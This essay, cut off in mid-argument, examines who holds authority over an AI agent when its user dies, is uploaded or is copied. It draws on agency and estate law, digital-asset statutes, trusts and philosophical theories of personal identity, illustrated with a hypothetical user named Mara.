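# Identifying the principal of an AI agent after its user is copied, uploaded or dies

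## Why copying, uploading and death leave an AI agent's principal unclear

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over time for someone, using tools, accounts or money. Its principal is the person or organization on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it must follow. The principal is clear as long as one living user owns the account and gives the instructions. It becomes unclear when that user dies, and would be even less clear if someone ran a working copy of the user's mind on a computer, which so far happens only in fiction and thought experiments. An executor, the original user, if still alive, or one or more copies might each claim to be the principal, and the agent might meanwhile keep paying bills and sending email.

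The law has long had rules for what happens to an agent's powers when the principal dies. Philosophers who study personal identity ask what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another time. The two fields developed largely independently, and an AI agent whose user has died or been copied raises questions for both.

### Giving orders, benefiting and answering for the result

The word "principal" comes from the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, such as brokers, lawyers and employees. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) takes its definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of the American common law, under which an agent agrees to act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". Both must be persons, and software is not a person in law, so the doctrine fits AI agents only by analogy. Kolt uses the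 analogy to identify where AI agents will cause problems.

That short definition joins two roles. The agent acts on behalf of someone who benefits from its work, and someone has the authority to instruct, correct or stop it. A third role is liability, which means answering for the agent's errors by paying or by facing a court. Kolt counts liability among the open questions about AI agents, and it is unsettled in practice too. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes a simulated crisis that Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, ran with senior executives. The mock company's contracts with vendors did not specify who answers when an agent errs.

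An ordinary user fills all three roles without noticing. Vogel retells the story of the investor Jason Yeh, who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It instead booked a table with a $200 cancellation fee. Yeh had given the order, would have eaten the dinner, and faced the fee.

Human arrangements often divide the roles of instructing an agent, benefiting from its work and answering for any damage. In a trust, for example, a trustee instructs a stockbroker, a child benefits, and the trustee answers to the court if the money disappears. Knowing who benefits from an agent's work therefore doesn't establish who can instruct it. The same roles separate when a user dies, because the user can no longer give instructions and someone else will receive whatever the agent earns. A copy of the user's mind could instruct the agent as easily as the original could, but it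 might own nothing with which to pay for the damage.

Lawyers also use "authority" for the range of things an agent may do, and Kolt discusses at length how an agent should interpret the limits of its own authority when instructions are vague. "Permissions" is a better word for this second meaning, which is easy to confuse with authority over the agent. The difficulty arises because an agent's permissions can remain intact (the passwords work, the bank accepts the payment) while authority over the agent is in doubt.

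Under the Restatement, an agent with unclear instructions should reasonably infer what the principal wants, and in some circumstances it must ask. That works for doubts about what the principal wants, but asking helps much less when the agent doesn't know who the principal is, since every claimant can claim to be the principal.

### One and the same, or exactly alike

In everyday English, people use "identical" for two different relations. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing. The morning star is numerically identical with the evening star because both names refer to the planet Venus. Exact similarity means being alike in every respect that matters for the purpose at hand. Two new copies of a novel can match to the last comma and still be two books, since burning one leaves the other unharmed.

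Neither identity nor similarity guarantees the other. A woman of sixty has little in common with the six-year-old in her childhood photograph, but on the ordinary view they are the same person. Two emulations started from a single scan might share every memory and character trait, but there would still be two of them.

Numerical identity is symmetric (if x is y, then y is x) and transitive (if x is y and y is z, then x is z). These rules cause trouble when one person seems to become two. In the argument below, M is the person before the scan, and A and B are the two emulations that run afterwards.

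1. Suppose that M = A, so that the person before the scan is the one now running as A.
2. Suppose also that M = B.
3. By symmetry, the first supposition gives A = M.
4. By transitivity, A = M and M = B together give A = B.
5. But A ≠ B. They run on different machines at the same moment, and an operator can switch off one and leave the other running.

The first two suppositions cannot both be true, because one person cannot be identical with two people who are not identical with each other. A more accurate scan would not resolve this, because A and B would be harder to tell apart but still two people. The same contradiction arises with a living human and one emulation.

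The argument leaves open which supposition to give up. Perhaps neither emulation is the person who was scanned. Perhaps only one is, in which case someone has to find what distinguishes it from the other. Or perhaps the name never referred to only one person, even before the scan. Theories of personal identity differ on this, so they imply different principals for an AI agent.

Any number of things can be exactly similar to one original, though the similarity tends not to last. If two of them, A and B, read different messages in their first minute, their memories differ from then on. The evidence an agent can check (passwords, memories, writing style) mostly concerns similarity, but an instruction to act "for me" appears to refer to one particular person. If two claimants match the old records equally well, the agent cannot choose between them by examining the match more closely.

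The proof limits who can be the original person, but not who can hold authority, because people hand authority to others every day. Two business partners, for example, can jointly instruct one accountant without being the same person. Parties who hold authority over the same agent at the same time are co-principals. The logic of identity doesn't settle whether copies could be co-principals.

### Mara's instruction and five things that could happen next

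Mara, an invented user, has a fund of her own savings and an archive of letters, photographs, recordings and notes going back decades. She connects both to an AI agent and writes, "Manage the fund and the archive for me." She sets no end date and does not say who should take over from her. The agent buys and sells investments, pays the archive's storage bills out of the fund, files new material, and approves or refuses requests to see the letters.

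If two people claim both the archive and the fund, the agent can give each of them a full copy of the archive, but they must share the fund or one must go without. However, the archive holds secrets, and a wrong disclosure is hard to undo.

Any of these could follow.

1. A scan leaves Mara alive, and one emulation of her starts to run. An emulation, or upload, is a running computer model of a particular person's brain, meant to reproduce that person's mind. The living original and the emulation both seem to remember writing the instruction.
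2. A scan destroys Mara's brain, and one emulation runs. The emulation is her only continuer, meaning anyone or anything that exists later with some claim to be the original person. There is also a body, and probably a death certificate, so an estate may make a claim as well.
3. A scan destroys her brain, and two emulations run. Philosophers call such a split fission. One emulation tells the agent to sell the fund's shares and the other tells it to hold them.
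4. Mara dies and leaves a will. Nobody has copied anything. The will names an executor, whom lawyers class as a personal representative: the person who manages a dead person's estate.
5. Mara dies, and a digital replica claims to be her. A digital replica is a chatbot or avatar that someone has trained on a person's messages and recordings, without any copy of the brain. It writes to the agent in her style and tells it to carry on.

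Case 3 differs from Case 2 only in having a second emulation, so comparing them isolates the effect of a rival. Case 1 also has two candidates, but one of them is a living woman with a passport and a bank account. Cases 2 and 5 each leave a single machine that says it is Mara, but they differ in how the machine came to resemble her.

### Which cases can happen now

Death needs no new technology, so case 4 can happen to any user of an AI agent today. Startups already use emails, photos and voice recordings to build digital replicas of the dead for family and friends, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (July 2026). Bennett and Bennett (2026), in *Big Tech is Becoming the Executor of the Dead*, point to a patent that Meta obtained in late December 2025. It describes a bot that watches a user's feed, prompts a language model trained on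 that user's past activity, and posts likes and comments in the user's name, including when the user is dead. A patent is not a product, and the startups' replicas mostly talk to mourners, but the step from there to case 5 is short. Meta's personal agent, Muse, takes messages through WhatsApp, according to Associated Press' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). A replica with access to the dead user's messaging account could try writing to the agent.

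Nobody has emulated a human being, and nobody is close. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's output, and an emulation does so by reproducing, at some chosen level of detail, the internal causes of that output. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which is close to a digital replica. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

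To build an emulation, researchers record the brain's activity while the subject is alive, map its wiring down to individual synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), and fit a computer model to both. The largest piece of human brain anyone has mapped at that resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Human proofreaders have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Researchers have also run simulations approaching the human brain in size on large computer clusters, using much simplified neurons, to test whether the hardware could handle the load. These simulations cannot contain a particular person's wiring, because so little of any human brain has been mapped.

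Research on fruit flies shows how far uploading still has to go. In 2026 researchers released a map of a male fruit fly's complete nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Enthusiasts soon had it "playing" video games, but Mineault (2026) examined the evidence that September in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of each cell. An influential 2024 model of the fly brain made up for the missing data by giving every neuron the same parameters and tuning one global constant by trial and error. The startup Eon Systems says it has connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body,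 but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* traces its published brain code to that 2024 model. A model with identical settings for every cell can reproduce some behaviour of flies in general, but it does not capture an individual fly, and uploading Mara would mean capturing her as an individual.

The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, calls human brain simulation "likely a few decades away" in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay that accompanies the work of Zanichelli and colleagues, finds it plausible that its readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, though not in the next few years. Such estimates can change quickly. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report expected a map of the mouse brain's wiring to take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly for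 proofreading. The Asimov Press essay now suggests about five years and $100 million, thanks to better microscopy and AI tools that trace neurons. University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* still puts a full map of the synapses in a human brain, which has some 86 billion neurons, far beyond what is technically or economically feasible.

The three emulation cases differ in how remote they are. Mapping a brain at the level of synapses destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice. Cases 2 and 3 extend that method, though today the person would die before the scan. Case 1 needs a scan that spares the brain, and non-invasive techniques such as functional MRI cannot resolve single neurons. Case 3 would probably follow soon after case 2, because the hard part is making the first emulation,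 and a second needs only a copy of the file and another machine. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, whereas a running model would need one or two terabytes of memory, roughly a millionth as much.

### Permissions that outlast the user

The agent in Mara's story is much closer to existing products than her emulations are. In autumn 2026, the large AI companies began selling assistants that work unsupervised for long stretches. *Chatbots to always-on AI* (Shivam, 2026) compares several of them. OpenAI's Dots, introduced on September 29, each have their own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 applications, and keep working on a project after the user ends the session. Google's Gemini Spark keeps working when the user's device is locked or switched off.

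These agents are useful because they hold standing access. xAI's agents, called Grok Bots, share one cloud computer that belongs to the user's account. Files, sign-ins and browser sessions on it persist between tasks, according to xAI's *Use the computer and apps*. Closing the laptop or phone does not stop a routine, according to xAI's *Frequently asked questions*. ChatGPT offers some users an "Always allow" button, which approves supported future actions in a connected account without further prompts. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* states that tightening a permission later does not revoke access that an outside provider has already granted. To stop future access, the user has to disconnect the account.

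All these off switches need someone to press them, which a dead user cannot do. Suppose that Mara used ChatGPT in this way and died on a Monday. On Tuesday, a task that she had set to run whenever a certain kind of email arrived could still run. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, if an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. After her death, the pre-approved actions would therefore continue and the rest would stay paused, until a payment card failed or someone got into the account. Agency and estate law would determine whether the agent's mandate had ended on the Monday, but the stored sign-ins would work either way.

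Some products set limits that Mara's instruction would break. Anthropic's Claude Duet checks a user's accounts every few hours without being prompted, but the user must approve each purchase. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that it may not trade stocks or move money between accounts even with approval. Claude Duet could therefore work on her archive but could not do most of the work on her fund.

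Technology companies' existing arrangements for dead users deal with access to accounts and data, which is not the same as the right to instruct an agent that works inside an account. Google's Inactive Account Manager and Meta's Legacy Contact cover who may look after an account or its data. Bennett and Bennett report that Microsoft now requires a subpoena or court order before it will even consider releasing an account's contents. Some of these arrangements also depend on the account being inactive. Google's default rules let the company delete an account's data after two years of inactivity, but an account may not look inactive if an agent still sends emails from it every week.

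## Control passes to the estate under agency and estate law

Courts already have a procedure for putting someone in charge of what a dead person leaves behind. If there is a will, the court usually confirms the executor named in it. If there is none, the court appoints an administrator, often a close relative. Either one becomes the personal representative, who collects the dead person's property, pays the debts and taxes, and hands the rest to the heirs. When an AI agent's user dies, the simplest answer is that the personal representative takes over the agent along with everything else.

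There is a strong case for letting agency and estate law settle the matter. The rules are public, in statutes and published judgments, whereas a technology company can rewrite its policy on dead users at any time. A court's appointment binds even people who dislike it, so a brother who wanted the job himself cannot keep giving the agent orders. The appointment also comes with a document that a bank clerk or a software company can check without deciding who or what now counts as Mara.

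The court also does not seem to need a theory of personal identity, because it is looking for someone to manage Mara's affairs after her death, and that person does not have to be Mara. An executor and an heir do not contradict each other the way two emulations that both claim to be Mara do, because neither claims to be her.

Lawyers can argue in two ways that control of the AI agent passes to the user's personal representative. They can treat the agent like a human agent whose employer has died, or like a piece of the dead person's equipment.

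### When death ends an agent's powers

Suppose Mara had hired a human stockbroker, rather than software, to manage her fund. In the United States, the usual starting point is section 3.07(2) of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Under that section, the death of an individual principal terminates the agent's actual authority, but only once the agent has notice of the death (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). "Actual authority" here means the agent's permissions, not the right to give the agent orders.

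Mara dies on a Monday. On Tuesday the broker, who hasn't heard of her death, sells some of her shares, and the sale binds her estate. On Wednesday her sister tells the broker, which ends the broker's actual authority to trade. The same section also protects third parties, because the termination takes effect against them only once they have notice too. A buyer who deals with the broker on Thursday, unaware of the death, may therefore still be able to hold the estate to the deal. Under section 3.11, this protection lasts only while the buyer can reasonably believe that the broker still has authority.

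The Restatement, written by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, influences American courts but does not bind them. The rule it replaced was much harder on people who dealt with agents. Judge Danforth applied that older rule in *Weber v. Bridgman* in 1889, for the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Paul Weber, who was living abroad, had given Hartwig a power of attorney, a document that authorises one person to act in another's name. About four months after Weber died, Bridgman paid Hartwig some $2,071 to clear a mortgage that Weber had held. Hartwig knew of the death, but Bridgman did not. Danforth held that the payment did not bind the estate, so the debt still stood. "There can be no agent where there is no principal," he wrote, and whoever deals with an agent takes the risk that the principal has died.

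Under section 3.07(2), Hartwig would also have lost his authority, because he knew of the principal's death. Bridgman could have argued that the termination did not count against him, but he might still have lost. Danforth faulted him for not asking questions when he had never dealt with Hartwig before and the power of attorney was not recent. Danforth also acknowledged that judges disagreed. Pennsylvania's courts had followed the civil law tradition of continental Europe and upheld acts an agent performed after the principal's death.

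Legislatures have since softened the rule. The Montana Legislature's *28-10-802. Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023) provides that death ends an ordinary agency only "as to every person having notice" of the termination. The Arizona Legislature's *14-5504. Revocation; termination; effect; notice* protects anyone who acts in good faith under a durable power of attorney without actual knowledge of the death, and that person's actions bind whoever inherits.

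Actual knowledge is a narrower test than notice, because in American agency law a person who has reason to know a fact has notice of it. An assistant who sorts Mara's mail might open an undertaker's invoice and file it under "bills" without thinking about what it means. A court could well find that the assistant had notice of her death, but it might not find actual knowledge. An AI agent with access to her inbox could be in the same position within hours of her death.

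Even a durable power of attorney ends when the principal dies. An ordinary one lapses earlier if she loses mental capacity, while a durable one survives that loss, as section 3.08(2) of the Restatement allows. Arizona's statute excuses people who did not know about the death, but not an agent who did. A principal in a coma still owns her property and has bills that the agent can pay for her benefit. When she dies, her heirs and creditors acquire claims on the property. If a power of attorney continued after death, people could use it to give away an estate without the witnesses that a will normally requires, and nobody would be left to revoke it.

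In *Hunt v. Rousmanier* (1823), US Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that a power survives the person who gave it only if it is "coupled with an interest" in the property itself. Hunt had lent money to Rousmanier, who gave him, as security, a power of attorney to sell Rousmanier's interest in two ships if the loan went unpaid. Rousmanier then died insolvent. Hunt owned no part of the ships and had an interest only in the proceeds of a sale, so his power ended when Rousmanier died.

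The American Law Institute's rules protect lenders more. Under sections 3.12 and 3.13, a power given as security for a duty survives the giver's death if the duty survives, as a debt normally does. This exception would not let Mara's AI agent keep acting on its own behalf, because it owns no share of the fund and nobody owes it money. But the exception could protect a lender. Suppose Mara's brother had lent her $20,000 and she had given him, as security, the power to have the agent sell certain shares if she failed to repay. After her death, the executor would control the agent, but the brother could still insist on that sale.

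### Whether software can be a legal agent

All these rules assume that the agent is a person. Kolt quotes the Restatement's official comment that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them. He describes this as the apparent consensus but finds its support thin, because the comment cites a single article and ignores earlier scholarship that took the opposite view. The words "at present" also leave room for a different rule later.

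An instrumentality is something that a person uses to produce a legal effect. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, notes that the Restatement illustrates the idea with dogs, citing a Massachusetts case in which a dog counted as the dangerous weapon in an armed robbery. The robber is responsible for what the dog does, because the dog has no legal duties of its own. On this view, Mara's AI agent is also an instrumentality, regardless of how skilled it is at financial tasks such as reading a balance sheet.

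Powell thinks the comment is out of date because it relies on an article written with fixed-rule programs in mind. He distinguishes these from autonomous systems, which respond to events nobody anticipated, and he would recognise autonomous systems as persons under agency law. An essay in Communications of the ACM reaches a similar conclusion for a more practical reason. It argues that making a program a legal agent would mainly protect the people who use or deal with it, because a large body of settled law would then apply to them.

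In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against treating software as a legal agent. They say legal agency begins with mutual consent, which software cannot give, and depends on penalties, which software does not fear. They also worry that companies would use the software's separate status to escape responsibility. After Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a customer, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A civil tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument.

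Kolt reports a compromise by the scholars Samir Chopra and Laurence White, under which the case for applying agency law strengthens as software becomes more autonomous. Another scholar, Simon Chesterman, objects that agency law is least useful when software is highly autonomous. A principal is not liable for acts outside an agent's authority, so perhaps nobody would have to compensate the software's victims.

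For now the instrument view describes American law better, but it has an odd result when the user dies. Section 3.07(2) ends an agent's authority, but an instrument has no authority, so Mara's death would not terminate her AI agent.

On this view, the notice rule still matters, but it applies to the brokerage firm that receives the software's orders to sell shares from Mara's fund. The firm is her agent in the full legal sense, so its authority to trade for her ends once it has notice of her death. The software might go on sending orders, but the firm should no longer carry them out.

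### How the personal representative takes over

If the law treats Mara's AI agent as a legal agent, control moves to her personal representative like this.

1. Mara dies. When the agent has notice of the death, its actual authority ends.
2. A court appoints the personal representative, who takes charge of the fund and the archive.
3. The personal representative can hire the agent afresh and become its new principal, or leave it switched off.

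If the law treats the software as an instrument, the steps are different.

1. Mara dies, and the software's legal position does not change.
2. A court appoints the personal representative, who takes charge of Mara's property. This includes the fund, the archive, any software that she owned, and her rights under her contract with the company that runs the agent.
3. If the contract is transferable, the personal representative takes over the account and uses the agent as Mara did. If it is not, the personal representative retrieves what data the company will release and, if the work needs to continue, sets up another agent.

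The new principal is the personal representative, not, strictly speaking, the estate. According to Powell, the Restatement treats estates and trusts as organisational arrangements that cannot directly hold rights or owe duties, so they are not persons who could act as principals. An individual or company must therefore instruct the agent.

Mara's executor takes over only what Mara had. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that even a living user is not clearly the principal. The company that trained the model, the company that hosts it and the developer who built the product around it all shape what the agent does, and the user can neither see nor change most of their choices. Inheriting Mara's account would not give the executor any control over those companies.

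The two views differ most over the weeks between the death and a personal representative's appointment. Suppose the AI agent buys shares on the tenth day, after the undertaker's invoice has arrived. On the agency view, it had no authority to do so, although a seller without notice might be able to hold the estate to the purchase. On the instrument view, section 3.07(2) does not cover the software, and a court would have to look at what the brokerage firm knew. In either case, the personal representative may be able to keep a good purchase. The Uniform Probate Code, a model statute that a minority of US states have adopted, lets a personal representative ratify acts that others performed for the estate before the appointment, if those acts would have been proper for a personal representative.

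Ratification requires knowledge, and in *Weber v. Bridgman* a bare record did not provide it. Hartwig had brought Weber's widow, the estate's administrator, a tin box that he said contained all the property he held for her. Bridgman's lawyers relied on an account, written on two small pages from a pocket memorandum book, that may have been in the box. The account listed the payment only as "May 13, De Kalb, Brooklyn" and a sum, and it named the wrong street. Danforth held that the widow had not approved a payment she had no way of recognising. An AI agent's log of its trades would have to be much clearer before an executor could meaningfully approve them.

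The executor's aims also differ from Mara's. She told the agent to manage the fund and the archive "for me", but her executor controls them for the creditors and heirs, to whom the executor owes legal duties. If the heirs want cash, the executor may have good reason to sell the fund. The executor may also stop paying to store the archive if nobody wants it.

The executor's control is also temporary. When the estate closes, the property goes to its new owners, along with the right to direct the agent's work on it. If Mara left the fund to a niece and the archive to a library, each would decide whether to keep an agent, and neither would have to continue Mara's project. Inheriting her property under estate law is not quite the same as succeeding her as principal.

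### What a dead user's accounts can yield

An executor who is entitled to the archive still has to get at it. Many US states have adopted versions of a model law, the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (2015)* (2015), which governs what a company must release from a dead user's account. Its order of priority is:

1. instructions that the user gave through the company's own online tool, such as Google's Inactive Account Manager, as long as the tool lets the user change or delete them at any time;
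2. instructions in a will, trust, power of attorney or other record;
3. the company's terms of service;
4. the act's own default rules.

The Arizona Legislature's *14-13104. User direction for disclosure of digital assets* enacts the top of this order. It also lets a user's instruction through the tool or in a will override a contrary clause in the terms of service, if the user accepted that clause only by agreeing to the terms as a whole.

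The order can split control of an agent between two people. Suppose Mara named her cousin in an online tool and later appointed a lawyer as executor in her will. The cousin could receive the letters in Mara's account even if the will directed otherwise, while the lawyer took charge of the fund. Under the act, the cousin is a "designated recipient", whom the law does not hold to an executor's standard of conduct.

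Without the user's consent or a court order, the default rules require the company to give the executor a catalogue of the user's messages, with names, addresses and dates, but not their content. In *Matter of Serrano*, which Bennett and Bennett describe, a New York court similarly gave a surviving spouse the contacts and calendar from a dead user's Google account but refused access to the emails. An executor in that position might know whom Mara's agent had been writing to but not what it had promised them.

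Even full disclosure may not give the executor control of the agent. The company may choose whether to give the executor full access to the account, partial access, or a copy of its contents. The executor could not instruct the agent through a copy of its files, though a copy would satisfy most heirs. The act gives the executor no wider rights than the user had, and according to the Uniform Law Commission's comments, a company need not let the executor take over the user's agreement if it can comply in another way. If Mara's contract with the agent's provider was personal to her, the executor might therefore receive the agent's notes and records but be unable to use the agent.

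The act also separates access from ownership. An executor who can read the fund's online statements does not gain the power to trade. That power has to come from probate law and the brokerage firm's procedures. Under the act, only the electronic records of the money are "digital assets", not the money itself. The agent's stored instructions and working notes probably qualify, since the act's definition of information includes software and databases, but only to the extent that Mara had a right or interest in them. The underlying AI model belongs to the provider.

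### Using a trust to avoid the handover

Mara could avoid much of this by creating a trust while she was alive. She would transfer the fund to a trustee, who would hold legal title and manage it for the beneficiaries she chose. Because the trustee, not Mara, would be the AI agent's principal, section 3.07(2) would not apply when she died. If the trustee had opened the agent's account, the contract would not need to be transferred either, because under the Uniform Law Commission's act, a trustee who opens an account counts as its user. Several trustees can serve together, but they need rules for settling disagreements.

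A trust is the closest thing in law to an instruction with no end date, but English judges developed the rule against perpetuities to stop the dead from controlling property indefinitely, and many other common-law jurisdictions adopted it. Under the rule's traditional form, it must become certain who is entitled to the trust property within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. If Mara's youngest relative was a baby at that time and lived to 90, the trust could leave that uncertain for about 111 years. England and Wales now use a fixed period of 125 years for most new trusts, and South Dakota has abolished the rule.

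Leaving the archive in trust raises a further problem, because a private trust normally needs beneficiaries who can take a negligent trustee to court, and a trust solely for the archive would have none. A trust that opened the archive to scholars might count as charitable, and charitable trusts can last indefinitely, but one that only kept Mara's letters in order probably would not count as charitable. The Uniform Trust Code, another American model statute, allows trusts for non-charitable purposes, with a suggested limit of 21 years on enforcing them.

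The same provision might allow Mara to leave money to keep an emulation of her running. She could not name the emulation as a beneficiary, because it is not a legal person, but she could set up a trust for the purpose of running it. The trustee would pay for the electricity, and a human chosen by Mara or the court would make sure the payments continued. The emulation would benefit but have no right to give the trustee orders.

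### Legal death in the three emulation cases

These rules of agency and estate law apply only once the user has died, so whether they apply to an emulated user depends on the legal definition of death. Most US states follow some version of the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1980 model law under which a person is dead when either circulation and breathing, or all functions of the entire brain including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped. The United Kingdom has no general statutory definition, and English courts have accepted the death of the brain stem as the test. None of these tests refers to memories, character or the possibility that a mind might continue elsewhere.

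In case 1 the scan leaves Mara alive, so no estate opens, the AI agent's mandate continues, and she is still its principal. If the emulation tells the agent to sell and Mara tells it to hold, the agent must hold. She could tell the agent to accept messages from the emulation, but the emulation would then be acting on her authority, which she could revoke at any time. If she later fell into a coma, a human agent under a durable power of attorney could act for her, but the emulation would still have no legal standing of its own.

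In case 2 the scan destroys Mara's brain, and her body would meet both of the statute's tests for death. The first is the irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem's control of breathing. The second is the permanent loss of heartbeat and breathing. A lawyer for the emulation might argue that her brain's functions have not stopped irreversibly, since a computer now performs them. But the computer would not control her body's breathing, and the argument would not affect the second test, which is sufficient on its own. A doctor would sign the death certificate, and her personal representative would take control of the fund, the archive and the agent, even if the emulation objected.

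In case 3, the second emulation makes no difference. Neither emulation is the personal representative, so neither can sell or keep the shares. Estate law avoids the puzzle of fission because control of the shares doesn't depend on which emulation is Mara.

Cases 4 and 5 are easier still. In case 4, Mara dies an ordinary death and leaves a will, so the executor it names takes over. In case 5, the digital replica has no legal claim to Mara's property, however well it imitates her, and the personal representative can tell the agent to ignore it.

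### The present legal status of an emulation

No human emulation exists yet, so no court has had to decide what one is in law. Lawyers would have to reason from rules written without emulations in mind. Powell lists the four kinds of person the Restatement recognises: individuals, organisations that can hold rights and owe duties, governmental bodies, and any other entity with the same legal capacity. An emulation's lawyers would argue that it is an individual. Their opponents would reply that it is a computer program, which the Restatement's comment expressly excludes.

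They would probably win today, though not because of any decision about minds. The comment addressed software that had no will of its own and served simply as a tool for its users. Powell argues that legal personhood for machines such as self-driving cars should depend on autonomy. His argument would be stronger for an emulation that could argue its own case in court, but a judge would have to extend the law to accept it.

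An emulation might avoid the problem by controlling a company. Powell discusses law professor Shawn Bayern's proposal to put software in control of a limited liability company that has no human members. The company would be a legal person and could act as a principal, while the software made its decisions. If Mara had transferred her fund to such a company before the scan, an emulation in control of it could keep directing the AI agent after her death. This arrangement depends on the wording of each state's company law, and Powell notes that legislatures could close the loophole. An emulation also could not transfer the fund after Mara's death, because her property would already belong to the estate.

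The emulation might itself be part of that property. The digital-assets act applies to electronic records in which a person has a right or interest. Its definition of information includes computer programs, and it has no separate rule for a file that can object to being handed over. If Mara had paid for the scan and stored the file in an online account, her executor could plausibly ask the storage company for it as one of her digital assets.

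### When the estate overrules an emulation that remembers

This last possibility illustrates the main objection to giving the estate control. In case 2, the emulation remembers choosing the investments, writing the instruction and worrying about who would read the letters. From its point of view, it lay down for a scan, woke up and found a lawyer selling its savings. The fund may also have been paying for the computer on which it runs. An executor could lawfully stop those payments to save the heirs money, which would switch off an emulation that sincerely believes it is Mara.

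Sincere memory is weak evidence of a right to property, so the objection does not show that the law is wrong. Both emulations in case 3 would have the same memories, and they cannot each own the whole fund. The digital replica in case 5 could make the same pleas word for word. Mara's creditors and dependants also keep their claims even if a machine remembers her plans. If an emulation could take the fund by asserting that it was Mara, people could try to escape their debts by arranging for a copy to be running when they died. Nobody yet knows how to assess the machine's claim, so a court-appointed human who owes duties to every claimant is a sensible precaution.

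But the objection does weaken the claim that estate law needs no theory of identity. In *Scott v. McNeal* (1894), a man had been missing from Washington for more than seven years when a probate court presumed him dead and appointed an administrator, who sold his land. The man then came home and sued. The US Supreme Court held the entire administration void because a probate court has no power over the estate of a living person.

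A lawyer for the emulation in case 2 could rely on that decision. If the emulation is Mara, then Mara is alive, and the executor's appointment is as void as the administrator's was. To reject the argument, a court would have to rule on personal identity and find that the emulation is not the living Mara. In practice it would cite the body in the morgue. Everyone accepts bodily death as the test when a user has died and nobody has made a copy, and the estate's claim to the agent is then sound. Against an emulation, the estate's claim depends on the assumption that Mara could not survive the death of her body.

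## Authority stays with the living human body

Animalists defend the estate's assumption that Mara cannot outlive her body. They hold that each of us is a living human organism and lasts as long as that organism does. Other philosophers hold that each of us is a brain, or part of one. On both views an emulation is at best a new person who resembles Mara, so it cannot base a claim to authority over the AI agent on being her.

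### Olson's thinking animal

The philosopher Eric Olson, the best-known animalist, claims in *An Argument for Animalism* (Olson, 2003) that a person is numerically identical with a human organism. Suppose Mara is sitting at her desk, typing her instruction to the agent. Olson's argument, applied to her, has three premises.

1. A human animal is sitting in Mara's chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
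3. Mara is the only thinking being in the chair.

It follows that Mara is the animal. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and Olson tries to show that rejecting any of them has implausible consequences.

Few philosophers deny that there is an animal in the chair. Those who do usually have to deny that any organisms exist. Some, for instance, think nothing can survive losing a single part, and organisms shed matter constantly. But if no organisms existed, most rival theories would fail too, because they describe people as made out of animals or as stages in an animal's life.

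Denying that the animal thinks is also awkward. It has a healthy human brain and a long education, and if it cannot think, presumably dogs cannot either. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker nevertheless denies that it thinks, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) sets out his reasons. He holds that a mental state has its typical effects in the same being that had the state. If surgeons moved Mara's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, into another head, her plan to sell some shares would take effect in the person who received it. That person must therefore be the one who made the plan. No animal moves with its cerebrum, so on Shoemaker's account no animal ever had the plan.

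The remaining option is that Mara shares the chair with a second thinker, an animal that thinks all her thoughts without being her. Lynne Rudder Baker compares them to a statue and its marble, which occupy the same space but are different things. Olson replies that Mara could never know which of the two she was, because the animal would have the same reasons to believe that it was the person. Brueckner and Buford (2009), in *Thinking Animals and Epistemology*, answer that Olson relies on an implausible premise about knowledge. Noonan, in *The Thinking Animal Problem and Person Pronoun Revisionism*, argues that "I" refers only to the person, even when the animal says it, so neither makes a mistake.

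These replies are coherent, but they need much more theory than the simple claim that Mara is the animal in the chair. If she is that animal, she cannot move to a computer. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson points out that a scan may leave an organism unharmed, injure it or kill it, but the organism stays where it was. A material thing can replace all its matter over time, as living bodies do, but not all at once, and moving it requires moving some of its matter. Sending information about an organism or a brain therefore cannot move it.

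### Williams and the two Guy Fawkeses

Bernard Williams argued against the rival idea that matching memories and character are enough to make someone the same person. In a 1957 paper, which Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011) quotes, he imagined a man called Charles claiming to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Everything historians can check fits, and some of what they cannot check explains facts that had puzzled them. Williams used his "reduplication argument" to reject the conclusion that Charles is now Fawkes.

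1. If this could happen to Charles, it could happen at the same time to his brother Robert.
2. Charles and Robert cannot both be Fawkes, since they are two people.
3. They match Fawkes equally well, so nothing could make one of them Fawkes and the other a mere lookalike.
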